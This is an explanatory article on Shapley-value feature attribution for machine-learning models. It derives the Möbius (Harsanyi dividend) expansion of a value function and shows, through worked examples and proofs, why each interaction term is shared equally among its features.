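# Shapley values from the Möbius expansion of a value function, and why interaction terms are split equally

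## Feature attribution as a cooperative game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a contribution to cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain together. Machine-learning researchers later used the same rule to divide a model's output among its input features. SHAP, a method and software library that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, made this one of the most popular ways to explain a model's predictions.

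A feature attribution splits a single prediction among the input features, giving each feature a number. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attribution shows how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant. Such an attribution is "local", meaning that it concerns one prediction, and the same feature may get a different number for the next applicant.

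For a linear model, β_0 + β_1x_1 + … + β_nx_n, the answer looks easy. Feature i adds β_i x_i to the output, so that is its attribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, accept this as reasonable but point out a hidden assumption, which is that β_i x_i compares the feature's actual value with zero, and zero may not be the right comparison. Models that combine features in other ways raise a harder problem. Take this small model with three features:

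f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 2 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2 − 6x_1x_2x_3

At the input x = (1, 1, 1), its output is 4. The term 4x_1x_2 adds 4 to that output only because features 1 and 2 are both nonzero, and the formula gives no basis for assigning the 4 to one rather than the other. The last term has the same problem because it involves all three features. Cooperative game theory has a standard way to handle such joint effects.

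### Turning a prediction into a game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Game theorists call a subset a coalition and v(S) its worth. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company whose profit on a given day, v(S), depends on the set S of employees who choose to work. Given the profit for every set of employees, one can ask how much of the total each employee should receive.

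In feature attribution, the features are the players. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the usual mapping, in which each subset of features is a coalition and its predictive content is the payoff. The value function v(S) is then the model's output when only the features in S are present.

It takes a decision to make sense of "only the features in S are present". A game takes a set as its input, whereas a model takes a complete vector, and most models cannot run with some of the entries left blank. As Chen and colleagues put it, machine learning models are not coalitional games by default. Whoever wants an attribution first has to choose a removal rule, a way of handling the absent features. The simplest rule uses a baseline, a second input x′ that stands for "nothing in particular". Present features keep their actual values and absent features take their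 baseline values:

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S})

Other removal rules average the output over many replacement values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) does this with a background distribution. Some rules average only over replacement values that are consistent with the features still present.

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the small model above gives a game with eight coalitions. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, list the same eight mixed inputs for an arbitrary model with three features. Here they are with their outputs:

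| Coalition S | Input to the model | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 5 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |

*Shapley Sets* (2023) notes that the empty coalition earns nothing in an ordinary economic game, but in feature attribution it stands for an uninformative baseline prediction, which need not be zero. Here that baseline is 2, so the amount to divide is the change from baseline to input, v(N) − v(∅) = 4 − 2 = 2, rather than the full output of 4.

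### The Shapley formula

The natural measure of what feature i does is its marginal contribution, the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) when i joins a coalition S. The trouble is that there are many of these. Feature 1 raises the output by 3 when it joins the empty coalition (from 2 to 5), by 7 when feature 2 is already there (from 3 to 10), by 3 when feature 3 is there, and by 1 when both are. The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average over all of them:

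φ_i(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! = 1 × 2 × … × n is the number of ways to order n features.

The factorials make sense if we think of the features as players arriving one at a time. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) explains the value this way. The players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and the Shapley value of player i is the expected change in the group's worth when i arrives.

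The weight on a coalition S is the probability that exactly its members come before player i when all orders of the n players are equally likely. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so this probability is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. Narahari (2012) interprets the weight the same way in *The Shapley Value*. Player i is equally likely to arrive in any position, so the coalitions of each size have a total weight of 1/n. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features.

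Feature 3 in the example therefore has four marginal contributions, to the coalitions ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 2} in turn:

φ_3 = 1/3 × (2 − 2) + 1/6 × (5 − 5) + 1/6 × (3 − 3) + 1/3 × (4 − 10) = −2

Only the last of the four is different from zero. The same calculation gives φ_1 = 3 and φ_2 = 1. Listing all six orders of arrival leads to the same numbers and makes the averaging easier to see:

| Order of arrival | Change from 1 | Change from 2 | Change from 3 | Total |
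|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 5 | −6 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

A single order is not enough, because a feature's contribution can depend on when it is added. Feature 2 raises the output by 5 if it is added after feature 1 and before feature 3, but lowers it by 1 if it is added last.

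The same reasoning sometimes gives the answer with little arithmetic. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers a parliament of 100 seats in which one party has 35 seats, five others have 13 each, and a bill needs 51 votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 otherwise. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it arrives third or fourth. That happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and the five small parties get 2/15 each.

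### The four axioms

Averaging over orders is one way to divide the total. The classic argument for preferring it to other ways starts from a set of conditions, usually four, that a good rule should meet.

Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the whole amount available:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n = v(N) − v(∅)

In the example, 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. The Shapley value meets this condition because the changes along any order of arrival add up to the same total, as the last column of the table shows. The name "efficiency" comes from economics, and Serrano admits that it is not quite right even there, since the group of all players is not always the most profitable arrangement. In the example, the coalition {1, 2} has the value 10 and the full set only 4. This does not matter for a prediction, where efficiency is just an accounting condition. Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as part of how the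 attribution problem is framed.

Symmetry requires interchangeable features to receive equal attributions. Formally, if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φ_i = φ_j. A feature's name and its column in the dataset do not affect its attribution. The Shapley formula satisfies symmetry because swapping i and j in every order of arrival turns the list of changes in v for one feature into the list for the other.

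A feature i is a null player if adding it never changes the value, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i. A null player's attribution φ_i must be zero, a requirement many authors call the dummy axiom. Feature 3 in the example is not a null player, because three of its marginal contributions are zero but the fourth is −6. Under the baseline rule, any feature that the model does not use is a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail under the rule that averages conditionally on the present features.

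Linearity concerns combinations of games. For any two value functions v and w on the same features and any numbers a and b,

φ_i(av + bw) = aφ_i(v) + bφ_i(w)

Suppose a bank averages the scores of two credit models. If both models use the same baseline, each coalition's value under the averaged model is the average of its values under the two models. By linearity, each feature's attribution is then the average of its attributions under the two models. The Shapley formula is linear because it only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights.

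People disagree about how well justified this last axiom is. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution forces a linear form onto the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has. Serrano, writing about economics, thinks that additivity (the case a = b = 1) has less normative content than the other axioms and serves mainly to keep the calculation simple. His objection seems fair if additivity is meant as a principle of justice among people, but it has less force for models, because many of them are sums of smaller models.

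Shapley proved that the average over orders of arrival is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Serrano finds this surprising because none of the axioms, except possibly the null player axiom, suggests marginal contributions. Narahari lists three axioms instead of four because he combines efficiency and the null player condition into one axiom about "carriers". A carrier is a set of players such that nobody outside it affects the worth of any coalition, and the axiom requires the members of a carrier to divide its whole worth among themselves. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* calls the same combined condition "efficiency".

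### What the axioms leave open

The uniqueness result applies once v is fixed, so it does not help anyone choose v. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the variety of value functions in use makes the result meaningless for model explanation. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the milder claim that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice and that authors should report it together with the attribution.

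In the small model, the attributions can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose we keep the input (1, 1, 1) but change the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The baseline output is still 2, so the amount to divide is still 2. Feature 3 is now a null player because it has the same value in the input and the baseline, and the attributions change from (3, 1, −2) to (2, 0, 0). Both sets of attributions are correct, but they explain the change in output from different baselines.

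Chen and colleagues describe a case where the change of baseline is easy to miss. They use an all-zeros baseline for a linear model that includes a person's gender. If the dataset codes male as 0, the attribution of gender for a man is zero. If an equivalent model codes male as 1, the attribution is −10, although the prediction for the man is the same.

Shapley values are also hard to compute, because the formula uses the value of every coalition and n features have 2^n coalitions. Three features require 8 values, 20 require about a million, and 30 require more than a billion. Herren and colleagues note that the models people want to explain often have hundreds or even thousands of features. This probably helps explain why Chen and colleagues found 24 distinct algorithms for computing or approximating Shapley values when they surveyed the field.

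Even when all the coalition values are available, as they are here, the formula does not show how each term of the model contributes to the attributions. The product terms affect φ_1 = 3 and φ_2 = 1, even though these values happen to equal the coefficients of x_1 and x_2 in the model. Deleting the term −6x_1x_2x_3, for example, raises φ_1 to 5 and φ_2 to 3. The third attribution, φ_3 = −2, does not match the coefficient of any term. Each difference between two coalition values can mix several terms of the model. Separating them requires writing v as a sum of simple games whose weights are its Möbius coefficients.

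## Writing any value function as a sum of unanimity games

The simplest kind of joint effect is one that needs every member of a group and nobody else. For a set T of features, the unanimity game u_T has the values

u_T(S) = 1 if S contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise

Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, describe the unanimity game on T as a vote in which each member of T has a veto. The motion passes if all of them support it, whatever the other players do. With three features, u_{1,2} is worth 1 at {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} and 0 at the other six coalitions. The empty set has no members who could be missing, so its unanimity game u_∅ is a constant, worth 1 at every coalition.

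Every value function is a weighted sum of these games:

v = Σ_{T⊆N} m(T) u_T

The weight m(T) is the Möbius coefficient of T. At a particular coalition S, the game u_T equals 1 if T lies inside S and 0 if it does not, so the equation becomes

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

The value of a coalition S is therefore the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself.

### Finding the coefficients

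The last equation determines the coefficients one by one if we start with the smallest sets. For the empty set it has a single term, so m(∅) = v(∅). For one feature it becomes v({i}) = m(∅) + m({i}), so m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). For a set T of any size,

m(T) = v(T) − Σ_{S⊊T} m(S)

where the sum runs over the proper subsets of T, meaning all of its subsets except T itself. The coefficient is whatever part of v(T) the smaller sets leave unexplained. Béal and colleagues put this in economic terms, as the earnings from cooperation that no smaller group within the coalition has already realised.

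For the small model with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

| Set T | v(T) | Total for the proper subsets of T | m(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| {1} | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| {2} | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| {3} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 10 | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | 5 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 4 | 2 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 10 | −6 |

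The three zeros occur because feature 3 changes the output only when features 1 and 2 are both present. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, calls player i "necessary" for player j if j contributes nothing to any coalition without i. He cites a lemma by van den Brink and colleagues that every set containing j but not i then has a coefficient of zero. Feature 1 is necessary for feature 3, so {3} and {2, 3} have zero coefficients. Feature 2 is also necessary for feature 3, so the coefficient of {1, 3} is zero too.

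Feature 3 is not a null player, even though the coefficient of {3} is zero. Dehez notes that a player is null exactly when every set containing it has a zero coefficient, and {1, 2, 3} has a coefficient of −6.

It is also possible to go straight from the values to a coefficient. Substituting the formulas for single features into the one for a pair gives

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

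For three features, the full set enters with a plus sign, the pairs with a minus, the single features with a plus and the empty set with a minus. The general closed form is

m(T) = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|S|) v(S)

Dehez and Béal et al. both set v(∅) = 0, so the empty coalition drops out of their versions. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) keeps it, as the running example requires. For all three features together, the closed form gives 4 − 10 − 5 − 3 + 5 + 3 + 2 − 2 = −6, as in the table.

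A set of t features has 2^t subsets, so its coefficient combines 2^t values. Computing every coefficient separately requires combining 3^n values in total, although faster algorithms avoid most of the repetition.

### Why the expansion exists and is unique

To prove that the closed form works for any number of features, we add up the coefficients of all the sets inside S and check that the total is v(S). Writing out each coefficient gives

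Σ_{T⊆S} m(T) = Σ_{T⊆S} Σ_{R⊆T} (−1)^(|T|−|R|) v(R)

Now take one particular R and see how often v(R) appears. It appears once for each set T that contains R and lies inside S. The sign is plus if T has an even number of features beyond those in R, and minus if it has an odd number. Let k be the number of features that are in S but not in R. There are C(k, j) ways to choose j of these k features and add them to R, so the total multiplier of v(R) is

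C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … ± C(k, k) = (1 − 1)^k

by the binomial theorem. This is 0 whenever k is at least 1. If k = 0, then R is S itself, which appears once with a plus sign. Everything cancels except v(S), so the expansion exists.

In the running example with S = {1, 2, 3}, the value v({1}) = 5 enters m({1}) and m({1, 2, 3}) with a plus sign and m({1, 2}) and m({1, 3}) with a minus sign, so it cancels when these terms are added. The *Formalization Blueprint for “An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics” by Darij Grinberg* gives the general form of this cancellation as a lemma. For any finite sets P and Q, the alternating sum over the sets between P and Q is 1 if P = Q and 0 otherwise.

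Counting dimensions shows that the weights are unique. A value function on n features is a list of 2^n numbers, one for each coalition, so the value functions form a vector space of dimension 2^n. The existence proof shows that every value function is a weighted sum of the 2^n unanimity games. Any 2^n elements that span a space of dimension 2^n form a basis, so each value function has only one possible set of weights. Béal and colleagues count 2^n − 1 dimensions because they fix v(∅) at zero and leave out u_∅.

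A direct argument also shows that the weights are unique. Suppose two different sets of weights produced the same value function. Their differences would not all be zero, but the differences for the subsets of any coalition would sum to zero. Let T be a smallest set with a nonzero difference. All proper subsets of T have a difference of zero, so the sum over the subsets of T equals the difference for T, which is nonzero, a contradiction.

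Béal and colleagues also mention a more obvious basis, made of games that are worth 1 at a single coalition and 0 at all others. In that basis, the weights are the values v(S). Moving to unanimity games is therefore a change of coordinates, and it loses no information because adding coefficients recovers every value.

### The expansion as a polynomial

Give each feature i a presence variable z_i, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The product of the variables of all the features in T is 1 when every one of them is present and 0 otherwise, so this product is u_T. The expansion of the running example is then a polynomial:

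v = 2 + 3z_1 + z_2 + 4z_1z_2 − 6z_1z_2z_3

No variable appears twice in the same term. A presence variable is always 0 or 1, so raising it to a higher power doesn't change its value. This leaves one possible term for each set of features, and the coefficients of these terms are the Möbius coefficients. Each value function therefore has exactly one polynomial of this kind. If repeated factors were allowed, it would have many, because z_1 and z_1² are equal at both 0 and 1.

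Guillermo Owen arrived at the same polynomial from a different direction in 1972. Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, give his formula, the multilinear extension of v:

f(z) = Σ_{S⊆N} v(S) ∏_{i∈S} z_i ∏_{j∉S} (1 − z_j)

If the presence variables describe a coalition S, the product for S equals 1 and all the other products equal 0, so f returns v(S). Multiplying out the brackets gives a second derivation of the closed form. Once expanded, the term for S contains the product of the variables in T only if S is a subset of T. Each feature in T but not in S then contributes −z_j rather than 1, which gives the sign (−1)^(|T|−|S|).

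The polynomial for the running example depends on the input and the baseline, even though it looks like the model with z in place of x. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), feature 3 has the value 1 in every coalition, and the polynomial becomes 2 + 3z_1 + z_2 − 2z_1z_2. The coefficient of {1, 2} changes from 4 to −2, although the model is the same.

### AND, OR and parity

Some very simple functions have long expansions. Consider three games whose value is always 0 or 1. AND is worth 1 if all n features are present, OR if at least one is present, and parity if the number of present features is odd. With three features, their coefficients depend only on the order of the term, which is the number of features in its set:

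| Order | Number of sets | AND | OR | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

AND is the unanimity game u_N, so its only nonzero coefficient is the 1 for the full set.

OR is worth 0 only when every feature is absent, so its polynomial is 1 − ∏(1 − z_i). Multiplying this out gives a coefficient of +1 for every set with an odd number of features and −1 for every non-empty set with an even number. Every non-empty set therefore has a nonzero coefficient, which makes 1,048,575 coefficients for 20 features.

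For parity, the closed form requires only a count of the subsets of T that have an odd number of members. Adding a fixed feature of T to each subset that lacks it, and removing it from each subset that has it, pairs every odd subset with an even one. Exactly half of the subsets, 2^(|T|−1) of them, are therefore odd. They all have the same sign in the formula, so the coefficient of a non-empty set T is 2^(|T|−1) if T has an odd number of features and −2^(|T|−1) if it has an even number. With 20 features, the coefficient of the full set is −524,288, although the function only takes the values 0 and 1.

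For a non-empty set T, the closed form adds half of the 2^|T| values and subtracts the other half. If the function's values are between 0 and 1, the coefficient therefore lies between −2^(|T|−1) and 2^(|T|−1). Parity reaches one of these limits at every non-empty set.

The long expansions of OR and parity come from the choice of building blocks. A unanimity game is an AND of presences, and OR is hard to build from those. It is easy to build from absences, since 1 − ∏(1 − z_i) is a constant minus one product. Exchanging the input and the baseline would have this effect, because every present feature would become absent and the reverse, and OR would then need only two coefficients. Parity is also a constant minus one product if we use the variables 1 − 2z_i, which are 1 for an absent feature and −1 for a present one:

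parity = 1/2 − 1/2 × ∏(1 − 2z_i)

Many nonzero coefficients are thus a sign that a function is awkward to write as a sum of ANDs of present features, but their number is not a good measure of the function's overall complexity.

### What the signs mean

For a pair of features, the closed form can be rearranged as a difference between two marginal contributions:

m({i, j}) = [v({i, j}) − v({j})] − [v({i}) − v(∅)]

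The first bracket is what feature i adds when j is present, and the second is what it adds alone. The coefficient is positive when j makes i more valuable and negative when j makes it less valuable. In an AND of two features, i adds nothing alone and 1 when j is present, so the coefficient is 1. In an OR, i adds 1 alone and nothing when j is present, so the coefficient is −1. In a parity function, i adds 1 alone but subtracts 1 when j is present, so the coefficient is −2.

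Negative terms often correct for double counting. Wei and Wei study a network in which each device i participates independently with probability p_i, and the value of a coalition is the chance that at least one of its members participates. For two devices with probability 1/2 each, the single terms are both 1/2 and the pair term is −1/4. Each single term includes the 1/4 chance that both devices participate, so their sum counts it twice, and the pair term subtracts it once. If all the probabilities are 1, the game is OR.

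A value function can have negative coefficients even if no feature ever lowers the output. For example, adding a feature to an OR never lowers its value, yet almost half of its nonzero coefficients are negative. However, Dehez points out that if no coefficient is negative, adding players can never reduce the worth of a coalition.

For larger sets the sign is harder to interpret, because it depends on whether the set's value is above or below the sum of the terms for its smaller subsets. In the OR of three features, the three single-feature terms add up to 3, the three pair terms bring the sum down to 0, and the triple term brings it back to 1. The triple term is positive even though the three features together have the same value as any one of them alone.

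*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes interactions with "discrete derivatives", which measure the joint effect of a group of features when some other set of features is already present. The Möbius coefficient is the special case in which no other feature is present. In the running example, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 4 without feature 3 and 4 − 5 − 3 + 2 = −2 with it. The coefficient of {1, 2, 3} is the difference, −2 − 4 = −6. The positive coefficient of {1, 2} therefore describes how features 1 and 2 work together when feature 3 is at its baseline, but at the actual input, where feature 3 is present, each makes the other less valuable.

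### From Shapley's lemma to Möbius inversion

Dehez credits the decomposition to Shapley's 1953 paper, *A Value for n-Person Games*, which also introduced the Shapley value, and Béal and colleagues do the same. The classical proof that the axioms allow only one rule relies on the decomposition, because linearity reduces dividing v(N) in an arbitrary game to the much easier problem of dividing the worth of a unanimity game.

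In 1959 the economist John Harsanyi interpreted the coefficients, according to Dehez, as dividends, positive or negative, that each coalition distributes among its members. In 1963 he published a solution for games with non-transferable utility, in which players cannot pay one another in a common currency. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, restates that solution with one number for each coalition. A player's payoff within a coalition S, multiplied by a weight that makes the players' payoffs comparable, is the sum of the numbers of all the coalitions inside S that include the player. Each member receives the coalition's full number, so in a game with transferable utility and equal weights, that number is the Möbius coefficient divided by the size of the coalition.

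The name "Möbius" comes from August Ferdinand Möbius, who studied a similar inversion for the divisors of whole numbers in the 19th century. Rota (1964) developed the general theory for partially ordered sets in *On the Foundations of Combinatorial Theory I. Theory of Möbius Functions*. In a partially ordered set, some elements come before others, but not every pair has to be comparable. The subsets of N are an example, where each set comes before every larger set that contains it.

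The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Möbius inversion* gives the general formula. If g(x) is the sum of f(y) over all y up to and including x, then

f(x) = Σ_{y≤x} g(y) μ(y, x)

where the Möbius function μ depends only on the ordering. For whole numbers in their usual order, the formula just subtracts the previous running total from the current one. For subsets, μ(A, B) = (−1)^(|B|−|A|) whenever A lies inside B, which turns the formula into the closed form for m(T). Game theorists had therefore been using a special case of Rota's inversion for about a decade before his paper, and they still tend to call the coefficients Harsanyi dividends. Machine-learning papers such as those by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn and by Tsai and colleagues usually call them the Möbius transform of v.

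## Why each term is shared equally among its members

The expansion turns a value function into a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its coefficient. Take one of these terms on its own, a game c·u_T that is worth c when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. For any non-empty set T, its Shapley values are

φ_i(c·u_T) = c/|T| if i is in T, and 0 otherwise

In the running example, the term 4u_{1,2} gives 2 each to features 1 and 2 and nothing to feature 3. The term −6u_{1,2,3} gives −2 to each of the three features. The constant term, u_∅ times its coefficient, has no members. It has the same value at every coalition, so every feature gets 0 from it.

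### A proof from the axioms

Three of the four axioms are enough to prove this.

The null player axiom gives every feature outside T an attribution of zero. Adding such a feature to a coalition S never changes whether S contains every member of T, so its marginal contributions are all zero. This axiom alone does not restrict the attributions of the members of T.

Let i and j be two members of T, and let S be a coalition that contains neither. S ∪ {i} lacks j and S ∪ {j} lacks i, so both coalitions are worth 0. This holds for every such S, so i and j are interchangeable and, by symmetry, must receive the same attribution. This is true for any two members of T, so all of them receive the same number a.

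Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the value of the full set minus that of the empty set, which is c − 0 = c. The features outside T receive nothing, so |T| × a = c and a = c/|T|. This holds whether c is positive or negative, so the members split losses equally as well as gains.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the three axioms for the same purposes in a more general setting, where a method can also assign scores to groups of features. Without symmetry, a rule could give each term entirely to the member with the lowest column number.

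Linearity is not needed for a single term, only for breaking v into terms in the first place. It may seem odd to rely on axioms about all possible games when we want to explain just one. However, Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms only have to hold for games that we can build by adding and subtracting subgames of v. A subgame v_S keeps every feature outside S permanently absent, so that v_S(R) = v(S ∩ R). The terms of the expansion all belong to this family. For a pair, for example,

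m({1, 2}) u_{1,2} = v_{1,2} − v_{1} − v_{2} + v_∅

The right-hand side equals the closed form for m({1, 2}) at any coalition that contains both features, and it cancels to zero at any other coalition. Anyone who accepts the axioms for v, its subgames, and their sums and differences must therefore accept equal shares.

### A proof by counting

Any rule that satisfies the axioms must divide a term equally among its members, and the equal shares also follow directly from the Shapley formula. When the features arrive in a random order, the game c·u_T is worth 0 until every member of T has arrived, and c from then on. The member of T that arrives last therefore receives all of c.

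In a random order, each member of T has probability 1/|T| of being the last member to appear. This is because swapping i and j in an order where i is the last member gives an order where j is, so there are equally many orders of each kind. Each member's expected contribution is therefore c/|T|. Adding a feature outside T never changes the term's value, so those features get 0 from it.

Here are the six orders for the term −6u_{1,2,3}:

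| Order of arrival | Change from 1 | Change from 2 | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In any single order, the last feature receives the entire −6 only because it is last. We also can't give each feature its marginal contribution to the other two, because that is −6 for each of the three, and the total would be −18 instead of −6.

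For the term 4u_{1,2}, the position of feature 3 makes no difference. Feature 1 comes after feature 2 in three of the six orders, so it gets half of the 4. The factorial weights give the same answer. Feature 1 raises the value only when it joins {2} (weight 1/6) or {2, 3} (weight 1/3), and these weights add up to 1/2. With more features, the same total weight of 1/2 would be spread over more coalitions.

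### Taking away a veto

Béal and colleagues derive the Shapley value without assuming symmetry, efficiency or linearity. They treat u_T as a vote in which each member of T has a veto, and ask what happens when one member loses its veto. With three members, each starts with a share of 1/3. If feature 1 loses its veto, its share falls to 0 and the other two shares rise to 1/2 each.

Now suppose we pick the member who loses its veto at random. Each member has a 1/3 chance of losing 1/3 and a 2/3 chance of gaining 1/6. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 1/9, so they cancel.

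Béal and colleagues turn this observation into an axiom. Replacing a unanimity game by the average of the games in which one member has lost its veto must leave every attribution unchanged, even when the unanimity game is only one part of a larger game. Their other axiom covers additive games, in which every coalition is worth the sum of what its members are worth alone. In such a game, each player receives its own worth. For three members, applying the first axiom repeatedly gives

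u_{1,2,3} → (u_{1,2} + u_{1,3} + u_{2,3})/3 → (u_{1} + u_{2} + u_{3})/3

The last game is additive and each feature is worth 1/3 in it, so each feature receives 1/3.

This route is elegant, but it probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that the members deserve equal shares. Under the axiom, each member is equally likely to be the one that loses its veto, and a sceptic could ask why.

### Games with interchangeable members

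The proof from the axioms used very little about unanimity games. It needed the features outside T to be null players and the members of T to be interchangeable, but it didn't matter that an incomplete set of members is worth 0. The same proof therefore gives a wider lemma. Suppose that

- every feature outside T is a null player, and
- v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for any two members i and j of T and every coalition S that contains neither of them.

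Then each member of T receives (v(T) − v(∅))/|T| and every other feature receives 0.

Features outside T again get 0 by the null player axiom, and the members of T get equal amounts by symmetry. Removing the null players from the full set one at a time never changes its value, so v(N) = v(T). By efficiency, the members' amounts therefore sum to v(T) − v(∅).

The second condition defines exactly what "the members of T are alike" means. Together, the two conditions imply that v(S) depends only on how many members of T are in S. We can turn any subset of T into any other subset of T of the same size by exchanging one member at a time, and by the second condition, no exchange changes the value. Features outside T don't affect the value either.

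The values of the subsets between the empty set and T therefore don't affect the attributions. Suppose the value is 0 when three interchangeable features are all absent and 1 when all are present. Each feature gets 1/3 whether the value with only one present is 0, as in AND, 1, as in OR, or even 1,000.

The lemma also gives the Shapley values for parity, whose expansion is very long. All n features are interchangeable, because only the number of present features matters. The full set is worth 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even, so each feature gets 1/n in the first case and 0 in the second. For 20 features, every attribution is therefore 0, and we don't need to compute any coefficients to find this.

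Counting arrivals confirms the result. The first feature to arrive raises the parity from 0 to 1, the second lowers it to 0, the third raises it again, and so on. Each feature is equally likely to arrive in any position, so with three features its average change is (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. With an even number of features the changes cancel, so every attribution in a 20-feature parity game is zero, although adding or removing any feature always changes the output by 1. Features other than null players can therefore get zero, as null players always do.

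Both conditions of the lemma are necessary. In the parliament with one large party and five small ones, the small parties are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. But the large party is not a null player, so the small parties divide only 2/3 among themselves instead of the whole 1.

### What the game leaves out about its members

The symmetry axiom depends only on the values of v. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics states it in terms of relabelling: if we rename the players, their payoffs move with the names. This version implies the one about interchangeable players. If we exchange the names of two interchangeable players, every coalition keeps its value, so the game is unchanged. The payoffs must then be unchanged too, so the two players must receive equal amounts.

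In a unanimity game, removing any one member from the full set takes the term from c to 0, and removing others leaves it at 0. Since this is true whichever member is removed first, the game's values provide no basis for giving one member a larger share than another. If a feature has a large numerical value, was expensive to measure or causes another feature, this affects its share only if it changes v.

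Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to the equal split with an example. Their function is the product (x_1 − x_1′)^100 (x_2 − x_2′), and both features are 2 above their baselines, so the output is 2^100 × 2 = 2^101. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature. They call this split unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect, because we can see from the function that x_1 has a much larger exponent.

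However, the four values of the game are 0, 0, 0 and 2^101, and moving the exponent of 100 from x_1 to x_2 does not change them. A rule that uses only these values gives the same result for both functions, so if it favours x_1 in one, it must also favour x_1 in the other. To favour the feature with the larger exponent, a rule needs more information, such as how the function behaves between the baseline and the input. Whether it should use that information depends on what we want to know. The output of the original function is far more sensitive to a small change in x_1 than in x_2, so the objection is a good one if we want to know about small changes. If we want to know what happens when a feature returns to its baseline, the two features have the same effect.

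#### A rare feature and a common one

Suppose a medical model adds 12 points to a patient's risk score if the patient takes a certain drug and carries a certain gene variant. Half of all patients take the drug, but only one in a thousand carries the variant. For a patient with both, many people would name the variant as the reason for the high score, since most patients on the drug don't get the extra points.

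With a baseline of no drug and no variant, the model gives the game 12u_{drug, variant}, and each feature gets 6. The variant's rarity doesn't affect this split because no coalition value depends on how rare the variant is.

This changes if the removal rule averages over a background distribution. Suppose that an absent feature takes its values with the frequencies above, independently of the other feature. The coalition values are then different:

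| Coalition | Value with the fixed baseline | Value with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 12 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.006 |
| {drug} | 0 | 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 |
| {variant} | 0 | 12 × 0.5 = 6 |
| {drug, variant} | 12 | 12 |

Averaging over the two orders of arrival now gives 3.003 to the drug and 8.991 to the variant, so the rare feature gets about three times as much as the common one.

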